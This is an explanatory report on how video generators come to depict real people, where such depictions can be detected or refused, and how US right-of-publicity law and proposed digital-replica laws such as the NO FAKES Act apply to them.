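# Detecting and refusing depictions of real people in generated video

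## How video generators come to depict real people

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces moving images, and in newer systems sound, from a written request, from pictures or recordings supplied by the user, or from both. A generated video carries a real person's likeness if others can recognise that person in it, chiefly by face or voice, and it can show the person saying or doing something that never happened. The law forbids some of these depictions and permits many others. Developers of generators, and the platforms on which videos circulate, try to recognise the forbidden ones and either refuse to make them or take them down afterwards.

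Forged pictures of real people are much older than video generators. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), making them by hand took skill and time, image generators removed most of that burden in 2022, and video generators began to do the same for video in 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the Chinese company ByteDance added safeguards to its generator Seedance in August 2026, after a dispute with Hollywood's trade body over clips that included one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. What a safeguard can achieve depends on how the likeness got into the video, which depends on how generators work.

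### From noise to frames

*SQuad* (2026), a paper on speeding up video generation, describes almost all current text-to-video generators as latent diffusion transformers. Developers train them in two stages. They first train a compressor, a network that shrinks a clip to a much smaller block of numbers (the latent), and a partner network that expands the latent back into frames. In Wan 2.2, a popular model whose weights anyone can download, the compressor reduces a clip about fourfold in time and sixteenfold along each side of the picture.

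Developers then train a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, to remove noise from latents. They blend the latent of a real clip, v, with random noise, n, in a proportion σ between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend, (1 − σ)v + σn, and a text describing the clip, and is trained to predict n − v, the direction from the clip to the noise. To generate a video, the system starts from pure noise, at σ = 1. The network estimates the direction, and the system takes a small step the opposite way. It repeats this, fifty times in a standard setting, until it has a clean latent, which the expander turns into video.

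The prompt affects every one of those steps. *Temporal Specification Guidance for Text-to-Video Generation* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, classifier-free guidance. The network makes two estimates of the direction, u with an empty prompt and c with the user's, and the system moves along u + λ(c − u). At λ = 1 this is the prompted estimate. A larger λ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so if the prompt contains a name that the network associates with a face, guidance moves the whole clip towards that face.

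MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* explains that some video diffusion models process the entire sequence at once, while faster hybrids such as CausVid predict one frame after another. When a model processes the whole sequence at once, nobody can inspect a finished opening frame while the rest is still being generated.

### Four routes to a likeness

The simplest way to request a real person is by name. If captions in the training data repeatedly pair a name with one face, a model can learn to produce that face; otherwise it makes up a plausible one. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference in four image generators, using the names of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia and an invented similar name for each. For example, "Jodie Foster" produced the actress's face, while "Jolie Fuster" produced no particular person's. To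 tell learned faces from invented ones without a photograph of the person, the test generates four pictures per name and measures how similar the faces are, since learned faces vary less. It also checks whether the faces resemble the generic ones that other names produce.

Resemblance to the real person rose with fame, which Alper and colleagues estimated from page views. The correlations were moderate, between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model, so fame accounts for only about 13 to 28 per cent of the variation, and a list of the most famous people is a rough guide to whom a model can depict. For the least-known tenth of the names, the test distinguished real people from invented ones about as well as chance. A private person's name will therefore usually produce someone else's face or one that belongs to no real person. The exact figures may not carry over to video generators, but the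 mechanism should.

A prompt can also produce a learned face without naming the person, through features that the training data associate with them. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explores this method and notes that it works only if the model has already memorised the face. *Position* (2024), a paper on prompts that hint at their subject, found that accurate pictures of celebrities were hard to get from descriptions in the older image models it examined, though some outputs did resemble them. A prompt can also produce a real person's face unintentionally. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022, reproduced an identifiable person from a prompt that seemed to describe only merchandise such as a T-shirt. A user who typed that prompt would have had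 good reason to think the face was synthetic.

Both of these routes work only for people whose likenesses the model learned in training. In 2024, *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* could still describe some of the most popular closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service, as limited to such likenesses. Reference files remove this limit because the user supplies the face or voice with the request, and it can belong to someone known only to the user.

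*MoCA* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) feeds a reference photograph into the model in two ways. The photograph goes through the same compressor as the video, and the result joins the video's latent. A general image encoder and a face-recognition network also extract a compact description of the person's identity from the photograph, and this description feeds into every block of the transformer as it removes the noise.

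Video generators reproduce real people's faces well, though unevenly. In *FaithfulFaces*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) made 600 videos with each of eleven systems, using photographs of 30 people and 20 prompts that called for turning heads, changing expressions and covered faces. They scored likeness with face embeddings, the lists of numbers that recognition software uses to compare faces. Higher scores mean a closer likeness. The commercial products Vidu and Kling scored 0.278 and 0.416, and the team's own system scored 0.542. ConsisID, an open model, scored 0.350 in this test but 0.55 in the test by Xie and colleagues, whose prompts specified hairstyle, clothing and background. The two tests also used different faces, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompts alone. But an effect of the prompts would be consistent with a boxing scene that Wang and colleagues show, in which the likeness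 weakens as the head turns and the gloves cross the face.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LPM 1.0* that a generator given a single photograph of a person has to make up the teeth, the profile and the wrinkles of an expression. Their model for conversational characters has less to guess because it accepts several pictures of one person, together with speech that drives the lips and the expression.

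Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance launched in July 2026, accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips per request and generates up to 30 seconds of video with sound, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The previous version, released in February, accepted up to 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips and generated up to 15 seconds, according to *Seedance 2.0* (2026). Prompts refer to the uploads by number. In one of ByteDance's examples, a Peking opera scene, three images supply the three performers and a fourth supplies the stage. Such a prompt can describe every movement in the scene without identifying the person in image 2. Google also promoted closer adherence to references when it released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in November, according to Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026).

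The remaining route is to alter an open-weight model by training it a little further on pictures of one person, so that it can generate that person on request. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict identifiable people, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

### Where a depiction can be stopped

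Between the request and the audience there are six places to intervene, and each offers different evidence.

| Point of control | Learned name | Description | Reference file | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reveals the name | Often has no name to match | Need not identify the person in the file | May hold only a private label for the person |
| Upload | No file to inspect | No file to inspect | Reveals the face or voice | Reveals the training pictures, if a hosted service does the training |
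| Model's weights | Developer can try to remove the face | Removal must reach the face as well as the name | Removal has little purchase: the face comes with the request | Further training can put the face back |
| Finished frames | Reveal the face | Reveal the face | Reveal the face, for comparison with the upload | Reveal the face, if a hosted service runs the model |
| Account | Identifies the user, not the person shown | Identifies the user, not the person shown | Can tie an uploaded face to its verified owner | Absent when the model runs on a private computer |
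| Posting platform | Has the video without the prompt | Has the video without the prompt | Has the video without the original files | Has the video, often with no record of the model |

Checking the finished frames can catch a real person's likeness however it got into the video, but only if the checker has a picture of that person for comparison. Such a picture is easy to find for an actor but usually unavailable for a private citizen.

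Hosted services tend to apply controls at several points. OpenAI reported that for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, it blocked celebrity names in prompts, filtered finished images for sexual content, required registration and suspended suspicious users, according to Kamachee and colleagues. HeyGen, which sells talking avatars, requires verification from the person depicted before it makes a custom avatar, and it subjects both uploads and outputs to automated and human review, according to *Avatar V* (2026). Google relies heavily on the user's account to control its Gemini avatars. The user must be a signed-in adult and record their face and voice with a phone or tablet, according to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*. In the company's video editor, a personal avatar may show only the account holder, according to *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (Bonggolto,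 2026).

All of this depends on the company running the model. Once people can download the weights, they can run the model without its filters, as happened with the first Stable Diffusion. The developer can then influence the output only through what it did to the training data and the weights before release. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available model for animating avatars from audio, discourages depicting real people without their consent and encourages anyone who deploys the model publicly to add content moderation. When someone runs the model privately, there is no separate deployer to add moderation, and the next point of control is the platform where the video appears, if it appears anywhere public.

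### Generated, real, permitted

People who argue about these checks often conflate three separate questions: whether a video is generated, whether it shows a real person, and whether that depiction is permitted.

Watermarks can help identify generated video. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* that every video from Gemini's avatar feature carries an invisible watermark called SynthID. The watermark does not establish who is on screen or whether that person agreed, but it helps because viewers are poor at recognising generated video themselves. Retta (2026), writing for the generator company Runway in *How does AI video generation work?*, cites a company study in which over 90 per cent of participants could not reliably tell five-second clips by its model Gen-4.5 from real footage. The study is limited because Runway was testing its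 own product and used short clips.

Determining whether a generated face belongs to someone requires comparing it with real people. The face a model makes up for "Jolie Fuster" belongs to nobody, barring a chance resemblance, but the one Stable Diffusion generated from the T-shirt prompt reproduced a real person's.

Whether a video may depict a real person depends on consent and on how the video is used. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of models that handle both text and images, states its rules in pairs: a model should not use a person's likeness to sell goods without consent, but it may depict public figures in news or documentary contexts. Authentic footage can also be forbidden, as when someone posts an intimate recording of a former partner without consent.

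### False refusals and missed depictions

A check can fail through a false refusal, where the generator blocks a permitted request, or a missed depiction, where the generator produces a forbidden depiction of a real person or the platform leaves one up.

Suppose a generator's rules forbid videos of Jodie Foster without her agreement, and a screenwriter asks for "Detective Jolie Fuster walks into a bar". A filter that matches only the exact name correctly allows this request, but it also allows one from a user who wants the actress and misspells her name. Widening the filter to near spellings blocks both requests. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reproduces an instruction for rewriting image prompts that takes the wider approach. The rewriting model must alter references to specific real people even when it does not recognise the name or the name is misspelled.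 A model following this instruction may well change the fictional detective's name too.

The same trade-off affects filters that rate each request from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to yield a forbidden depiction, and block everything at or above some threshold. Lowering the threshold means the filter misses fewer forbidden depictions but refuses more permitted requests. As long as some permitted requests score above some forbidden ones, no threshold avoids both errors. Reducing both requires better evidence, for instance from examining the uploads as well as the prompt, or from confirming that the user is the person in the picture.

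When most requests are permitted, even a filter with a low error rate can wrongly block more requests than it correctly blocks. In a hypothetical case, a filter receives a million requests, 1,000 of them forbidden. It catches 90 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore lets through 100 forbidden depictions and refuses 9,990 permitted requests, about eleven for every forbidden one it stops.

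## The right of publicity

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control certain uses, mostly commercial, of their name, image, voice or likeness. In the United States it comes from state law, and states define it differently. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analysis that found 35 states recognised the right as of 2020 and 25 have statutes on it.

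Celebrities bring the best-known cases, but ordinary people can sue too. A former high school teacher in California sued the genealogy company Ancestry.com for using the names and likenesses of students and teachers to promote its subscriptions. In March 2026 a federal judge narrowed the suit but found the likeness claims plausible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026).

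### One advertisement, several laws

In another lawsuit, a lifestyle content creator alleges that the underwear company EBY used AI to make a deepfake of her and posted a video in which she appeared partially nude. According to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*, she had agreed to be a brand ambassador but says the company went far beyond what she agreed to. A video like this could break several laws at once, because each protects something different.

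Suppose a generated video uses a woman's face to advertise underwear without her permission. Publicity law protects the commercial value of her identity, so she could object to this use even if the video were flattering. Privacy law protects her feelings and her wish to be left alone, whether or not the video sells anything. Defamation requires a false statement that damages her reputation, and might apply if viewers believed she had really posed that way. A prominent "AI-generated" label would weaken the defamation claim but would do much less to the publicity claim, because the video would still use her face to sell underwear.

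Copyright normally belongs to whoever made a picture or recording. If the company had fed someone's photograph of her into a generator, the photographer might have a claim, but she owns no copyright in her own face. Federal trademark law, chiefly the Lanham Act, covers false endorsement, where buyers wrongly believe she approved the product. That claim can be hard to make. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), a case about cloned voices, a federal judge accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark, but dismissed two voice actors' trademark claims because they had not shown that their voices identified the source of a product, as a trademark must.

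### How courts came to recognise the right

Abigail Roberson sued after her face appeared on 25,000 posters for a brand of flour, and in 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her. The state legislature responded the next year by passing what are now sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, as Rijo recounts. These sections gave people a privacy right to stop unwanted commercial uses of their names and pictures.

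Half a century later, a dispute arose between two chewing-gum companies that the right to privacy could not easily explain. According to the Second Circuit (1953), the federal appeals court in New York, Haelan Laboratories had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell gum. Its rival Topps knew of these contracts and deliberately persuaded players to authorise it as well. The players had agreed to both uses, so neither hurt their feelings. If the players had only a right to be left alone, Haelan had bought little more than a promise that they would not sue it.

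Judge Frank (1953), in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc*, held that the players had a separate right in the value of their photographs, which they could license exclusively. He called it the right of publicity. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision (*Topps Chewing Gum, Inc. v. Haelan Labs., Inc*, 1953). The court in *Crump v. Beckley Newspapers* later described privacy as protecting "individual personality and feelings" and publicity as a remedy for unjust enrichment.

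The Supreme Court has heard only one case on the right of publicity. In his act, Hugo Zacchini was shot from a cannon into a net some 200 feet away, which took about 15 seconds. According to Justice White's majority opinion, a freelance reporter for a television station brought a small film camera to the Ohio fair where Zacchini was performing in August 1972. The station then broadcast the entire act. It argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, allowed it to do so as news.

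The justices disagreed by five votes to four. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that people who could watch the act free on television would be less willing to pay to see it, and that the broadcast threatened Zacchini's ability to earn a living. The majority compared the right of publicity to copyright and patent law, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co. (1977)*.

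Performers can use this reasoning against generated video, since a free synthetic performance may also reduce what audiences will pay for a real one. But Zacchini had performed the act, and the station had shown all of it. *Zacchini* does not settle how the First Amendment applies to a generated performance that its subject never gave.

### What a claimant has to prove

According to Rijo's summary of the law, a claimant usually has to prove that the defendant used their identity for commercial gain without permission and harmed them by doing so. States differ on what counts as identity, which uses are commercial and what the defendant had to know.

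California's *Civil Code section 3344* applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell something, without prior consent. A photograph, still or moving, counts if a viewer can reasonably tell with the naked eye that it shows the claimant. Uses in news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns are exempt. If a court orders the defendant to stop publishing the material, the defendant has two business days to comply unless the order sets another deadline.

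The claimant recovers the greater of $750 or their actual losses, plus any profits from the use that those losses don't include. Suppose a furniture shop runs a generated advertisement starring an actor who would have charged $5,000. The actor shows that the advertisement brought in $40,000, and the shop proves $25,000 in deductible expenses. The actor recovers the $5,000 fee and the $15,000 profit. If the shop can't prove its expenses, it owes the full $40,000 as profit in addition to the fee, because the actor only has to prove revenue.

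California courts also recognise a common-law right, developed by judges rather than the legislature. It is broader than the statute in two ways that matter for generated video. First, the defendant's advantage from using someone's identity can be commercial "or otherwise", in the words of *Ross v. Roberts* (2013), quoted by the legal research company Alexi. Second, the common-law right covers imitated voices, as the singer Bette Midler established in her case against Ford, while the statute covers only a person's actual voice, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law*. A synthetic copy is not clearly an actual voice or an imitation, so a Californian whose voice has been cloned has good reason to sue under both the statute and the common law.

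New York has no common-law right of publicity, so claims rest on sections 50 and 51. Oetken lists four elements: use of the claimant's name, portrait, picture or voice, within New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent. Oral consent is therefore not enough, and knowledge is not an element. Advertising means soliciting customers for a product or service, and trade means a use that draws business to the firm. Courts exclude newsworthy uses and matters of public interest. The claimant normally has one year from first publication to sue.

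New York's highest court has interpreted "portrait" and "picture" broadly. In 2018, in a case the actress Lindsay Lohan brought against a video-game company, it held that a computer-generated image can be a portrait. A cartoon can also qualify if people recognise its subject. A generator's output can therefore break the law even if it contains no part of a real photograph.

Tennessee went further with its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024. The act extended a 1984 statute to cover voices, real or simulated. It also made people liable for distributing technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorisation, according to a law firm's summary that Rijo cites. The Motion Picture Association testified against the bill, warning that the measure could interfere with its members'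 ability to portray real people and events.

The scope of the provision on tools depends on the words "primary purpose". A general video generator such as Seedance makes landscapes, cartoons and invented characters as well as real people, so its developer can argue that copying someone is a minor use. That argument is much harder to make for anyone distributing one of the nearly 35,000 model variants that Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found, because each was made to depict an identifiable person.

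### Cloned voices in New York

*Lehrman v. Lovo* tested how an old statute applies to voice clones. Lovo sells software that turns text into speech. Through the freelance marketplace Fiverr, its staff hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage to record scripts, paying them $1,200 and $400 respectively. The staff assured Lehrman that his recordings were only for internal research and told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman and Sage later heard a podcast narrated by what sounded like Lehrman's voice, and found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

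Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case, but in July 2025 Oetken let the claims under sections 50 and 51 go ahead, along with claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection law. As judges do at that stage, he assumed that the actors' allegations were true and decided only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling does not establish that Lovo did what they allege.

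Lovo mainly argued that because New York had passed a separate provision on digital replicas of dead people, the older sections must not cover replicas of living people. Oetken rejected this because courts had already applied those sections to digital images of living people, so the legislature did not need to include them in the new provision. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture". The invented names did not protect Lovo either, because the actors alleged that it had fully copied their voices.

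The actors also risked missing New York's one-year deadline, because Lovo had publicised the clones more than a year before the suit. But the one-year period restarts when someone republishes the material, and a voice clone keeps producing new recordings. Oetken found it plausible that these recordings counted as republication. If other courts agree, a company that keeps a person's likeness available in a generator could face a new claim with each clip.

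The copyright claims mostly failed. Federal law lets people imitate the sounds in a protected recording as long as they don't copy the recording itself, and Oetken held that this covers imitation by AI. He let Sage pursue a claim over Lovo's use of her original recording, and he allowed both actors to rewrite their claim about training, in which they had not explained what training involves. The law blog post *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), which uses "ROP" for the right of publicity, calls the opinion a useful guide without endorsing every detail.

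### After death

The commercial value of a famous face can pass to heirs like other property, while a right that protects only a person's feelings has no obvious reason to outlive them. But in 1979 the California Supreme Court held that the publicity rights of Bela Lugosi, who had played Dracula, ended when he died. In 1985 the state legislature created a right lasting 50 years after death, which it extended to 70 in 1999, according to Winston & Strawn's *From Dracula to Drag Race*.

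The right of publicity lasts for 20 years after death in Virginia, 40 in New York, 70 in California and 100 in Oklahoma, and is potentially unlimited in Tennessee. For an actor who died in 1990, protection would have ended in 2010 in Virginia but would last until 2060 in California and 2090 in Oklahoma.

Laws in both California and New York now cover digital replicas of dead people. Rijo reports that minimum damages in California are $10,000 for a replica of a dead person, compared with $750 for a living person. But Winston & Strawn point out that in California only celebrities can leave publicity rights to their heirs. A family cannot use this statute over a generated advertisement showing their dead grandmother if her likeness had no commercial value.

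### Who is liable for the clip

Suppose the owner of a mattress shop gives a generator a photograph of an actor, asks for a video of the actor recommending the shop's mattresses, and posts the result on a social network. The owner, the company that runs the generator and the social network might each be liable.

The shop owner is the easiest target. He chose the actor, knew that he had no permission and used the video to sell mattresses. The generator's terms of service don't protect him from the actor. Lovo promised its subscribers full commercial rights to whatever they made, but Oetken observed that the subscribers could be liable under New York's statute, so he let the claim that Lovo had misled its customers proceed. Often, though, the user is anonymous or has no money. *Judge Kendall Adopts and Enforces a SAD Scheme Standing Order*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, lists a case in which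 scammers used the politician Mike Huckabee's name and image to sell cannabis products in Facebook advertisements. Huckabee sued Facebook's owner, Meta.

The company behind the generator faces more legal risk if it uses the likeness to promote its own product. Lovo put the actors' clones in tutorials and marketing. Reface, a face-swapping app, offered users a library of clips of well-known people and put its watermark on the results. Kyland Young, a contestant on the television show *Big Brother*, sued Reface's maker, NeoCortext, and argued that the watermarked clips worked as advertisements. In December 2024 a federal appeals court let his publicity claim continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024). In the mattress case, the company did not use the likeness to promote its product. It can argue that only the shop owner chose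 and used the likeness. It can also argue that, because it handles millions of uploads, it did not use this one *knowingly*, as California's statute requires for liability.

Toolmakers have also argued that federal copyright law overrides publicity claims, so far with little success. The argument failed for NeoCortext, and Oetken found that copyright law did not bar the claims against Lovo. The radio host David Greene alleges that the synthetic male host in Google's NotebookLM, which he calls "Charlie", sounds so much like him that ordinary listeners mistook it for him, according to *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026). On 23 July 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court. He held that copyright law does not displace Greene's claims because they concern the voice the product generates rather than the recordings used to train it, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google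 suffers another legal setback* (2026) reports. The state court still has to decide whether "Charlie" violates Greene's rights.

Other 2026 rulings against makers of image and video generators were based on different laws or on procedure. In February a judge barred OpenAI on trademark grounds from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). In April Getty Images won the right to proceed with copyright and trademark claims against the maker of Stable Diffusion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

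Elon Musk's xAI is being sued over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok made of real people. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists claims under California's publicity statute, along with claims for defamation, intrusion into private affairs, emotional distress and defective design. In September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That decision does not settle whether a company violates someone's right of publicity when its general-purpose generator depicts them at a user's request.

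A social network that only hosts the video has a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This blocks most claims over users' posts. But the section has an exception for laws "pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree over whether that includes state publicity law.

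In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property. The judges reasoned that state laws vary widely and that exposing websites to all of them would defeat the purpose of the protection. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed. The television presenter Karen Hepp had found a security-camera photograph of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The majority saw nothing in the exception that limits it to federal law, and let her claim under Pennsylvania law proceed. The comparison with copyright in *Zacchini* supports treating publicity as intellectual property, though it doesn't settle whether Congress meant to include state law. For now, the actor in the mattress video could bring a claim against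 the social network in Philadelphia that Section 230 would block in Los Angeles.

Even if Section 230 does not bar the claim, the actor must still prove every element against the network. California exempts the owners and employees of advertising media unless they knew that the use was unauthorised. A specific complaint to the network could therefore be important evidence of what they knew from then on.

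Section 230 is a weaker defence for companies that help to make the material. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts have become more reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases early on this ground. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the court in one case against Meta held that Section 230 does not cover generative AI's changes to advertisers' text, though the plaintiffs lost anyway. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes how users of the social network X could tag Grok in a post and have it publish the altered picture in reply. It is hard to call such a picture information that someone else provided when the same business ran the generator and the network.

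### A private person in a free clip

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague, generates a video of him sobbing and begging for his job, and posts it for laughs, earning nothing. The colleague is recognisable, did not consent and may suffer more than the actor in the mattress advertisement, but publicity law gives him little protection.

In New York he has no claim under sections 50 and 51, because the video neither advertises anything nor draws trade to a business. California's statute has the same gap. The social network's paid advertisements next to the video are not enough by themselves, because the use must be directly connected with the advertising. California's common-law right is more promising because the poster's advantage need not be commercial, but he would have to persuade a court that getting laughs is an advantage. A broader provision in Tennessee's amended statute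 covers anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public without authorisation.

Even if the colleague found a commercial use to sue over in California, he might also recover only $750 for any loss he can't prove, because he has no usual fee to claim and there may be no profits to recover. If he loses, he may have to pay the other side's legal fees, because the statute awards them to whichever side wins.

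The colleague could sue for defamation if viewers believed the scene was real, but a caption admitting that it is AI-generated would weaken that claim. Privacy law might help, depending on the state and on how cruel the video is. The law may offer private people little when nobody is selling anything. *Marketing a “California Ethos” Doesn’t Support a California Publicity Rights Lawsuit*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a man who was criticised by a woman in a Facebook group about dating and sued a wide range of people and companies connected with the posts. The court rejected his case. The woman's account of her own experience has a much stronger claim to protection as speech than an invented video of a man begging, but that difference matters little in publicity law, where the main test is whether someone used a likeness to sell something. To protect the colleague, legislators would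 have to regulate the replica itself, as the proposed federal NO FAKES Act would.

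## Laws and bills on digital replicas

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated representation of an identifiable person's face or voice. Laws on replicas regulate the fake performance itself, so they can help someone like the colleague in the sobbing video, whose tormentor sold nothing. As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal law of this kind. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which has cleared a committee but not the full Senate. California has narrower laws for performers, Denmark's government has proposed a ban on sharing unauthorised imitations, and British actors are campaigning for similar rights.

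### What counts as a replica

The right of publicity covers many ways of evoking a person, including a name or a recognisable cartoon, but it applies mostly to commercial uses. Replica laws cover a narrower set of depictions but apply to more uses. The NO FAKES Act defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" of a particular person, living or dead, whose "voice or visual likeness" must be "readily identifiable".

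"Computer-generated" excludes human impersonators, such as the singer who imitated Bette Midler for Ford. "Highly realistic" excludes cartoons. "Voice or visual likeness" covers a cloned voice without a picture. The bill does not specify who must find the person "readily identifiable". The colleague's coworkers would recognize him but strangers would not, so a court would have to decide whose recognition counts.

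The bill also requires that the person "did not actually perform or appear" in the clip, or that someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of a real appearance. Brightening the footage of a real interview would not count, but re-animating the speaker's lips so that she appears to endorse a product probably would. The bill exempts remixing, remastering and sampling that the copyright holder has authorised.

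California's two 2024 statutes, AB 2602 and AB 1836, use almost the same definition without the words "newly created". An earlier draft of the Danish law, in English translation, refers to "realistic digitally generated imitations of personal characteristics". It omits "highly", so it may cover cruder fakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on intimate images, is stricter about realism and covers a fake only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic picture.

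| Law or bill | Photorealistic clip | Cartoon | Cloned voice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's sections 50 and 51 | Yes, in advertising or trade | Yes, in advertising or trade, if people recognise the subject | Yes, in advertising or trade, on Oetken's reading |
| California's 2024 definition | Yes | No | Yes |
| NO FAKES Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Danish proposal | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

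A clip can replicate a person's voice without replicating their appearance. If an animated bear speaks in an actor's cloned voice, the soundtrack is a replica of the actor, and a filter that checks only faces would miss it.

### Who holds the right

The bill gives every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of themselves, whether or not their likeness has commercial value. This is a property right that individuals can license, but they cannot sell it outright while alive or lose it to creditors in bankruptcy.

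A licence from a living adult can last at most ten years. It must be in writing, carry that person's signature, and include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". If an adult actor signed a contract letting a studio generate her "for any purpose, forever", the licence would last at most ten years, and "for any purpose" would probably invalidate it. For someone under 18, the limit is five years, a court must approve the licence, and it ends when the person turns 18. None of these limits applies to a licence governed by a union agreement that addresses digital replicas. After a licence expires, the studio can keep using replicas it has already put into films, as long as it follows the licence's terms.

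After a person's death, the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that they used the voice or likeness publicly in the two years before each renewal. The committee's version counts the continued sale of a film or recording as use, so a film star's estate should find renewal easy. A family with no films or recordings to sell would probably lose the right after ten years. Even so, they would have had a right over their relative's likeness that California's statute may deny them.

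### Making, sharing and selling tools

The bill creates liability for making a replica available to the public without authorisation, not for merely generating one, so a user who generates a clip of a neighbour and never shows it is not liable under it. Someone who posts the clip is liable only if they know that it is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid finding out. An "AI-generated" label is not a defence. The bill has exceptions for news, documentary, satire and similar uses, but they don't apply to sexually explicit replicas.

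Companies and individuals can also be liable for distributing a product or service that makes replicas if it is primarily designed to replicate "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation, it has little other commercial purpose, or its distributor promotes it for that use. Tennessee's ELVIS Act has a similar test based on a tool's primary purpose.

As under that act, model variants tuned to depict one person are easier targets than a general video generator such as Seedance. A general generator would normally fall outside all three tests. The bill then protects its developer from liability for replicas that users publish. A face-swapping app that accepts any photograph is harder to classify. It is made to depict real people, but its developer can argue that it is not made to depict any "specifically identified" person.

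### How a complaint would work

For sites that mainly host users' uploads, liability starts with a notice. The site registers an agent with the Copyright Office to receive these notices. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the person and the clip, gives the clip's location, and states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies.

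The site keeps its legal protection, known as a safe harbour, if it removes the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours or days. The site must also remove identical copies uploaded after it has processed the notice, which it finds using a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file that is effectively certain not to match different material. Matching fingerprints is much easier than recognising a face, but it stops far less, because a newly generated video of the same person will not match and the person depicted has to send another notice. Apart from this matching, the bill imposes no duty to monitor uploads.

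The uploader can respond with a counter-notice explaining, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake. If the complainant doesn't sue, the site may restore the clip after at least 14 days, but it doesn't have to. The complainant can sign electronically, but the uploader needs a physical signature witnessed in person by a notary.

A complainant who knowingly lies in a notice owes $25,000 or the losses the lie caused, including legal costs, whichever is greater. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing lie. The same penalties apply to false counter-notices.

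If the uploader is anonymous, the complainant can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the site to identify the uploader. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is complete, without a judge first considering whether the complaint is likely to succeed.

### What a violation would cost

The winner of a lawsuit would receive their actual losses plus any remaining profits from the replica, or a fixed sum if that is greater. The fixed sum would be $5,000 per work against an individual and $25,000 per work against a company that is not an online service. An online service that has tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules would also owe $25,000 per work. One that has not tried would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work, which 150 viewings would reach if each counts as a transmission.

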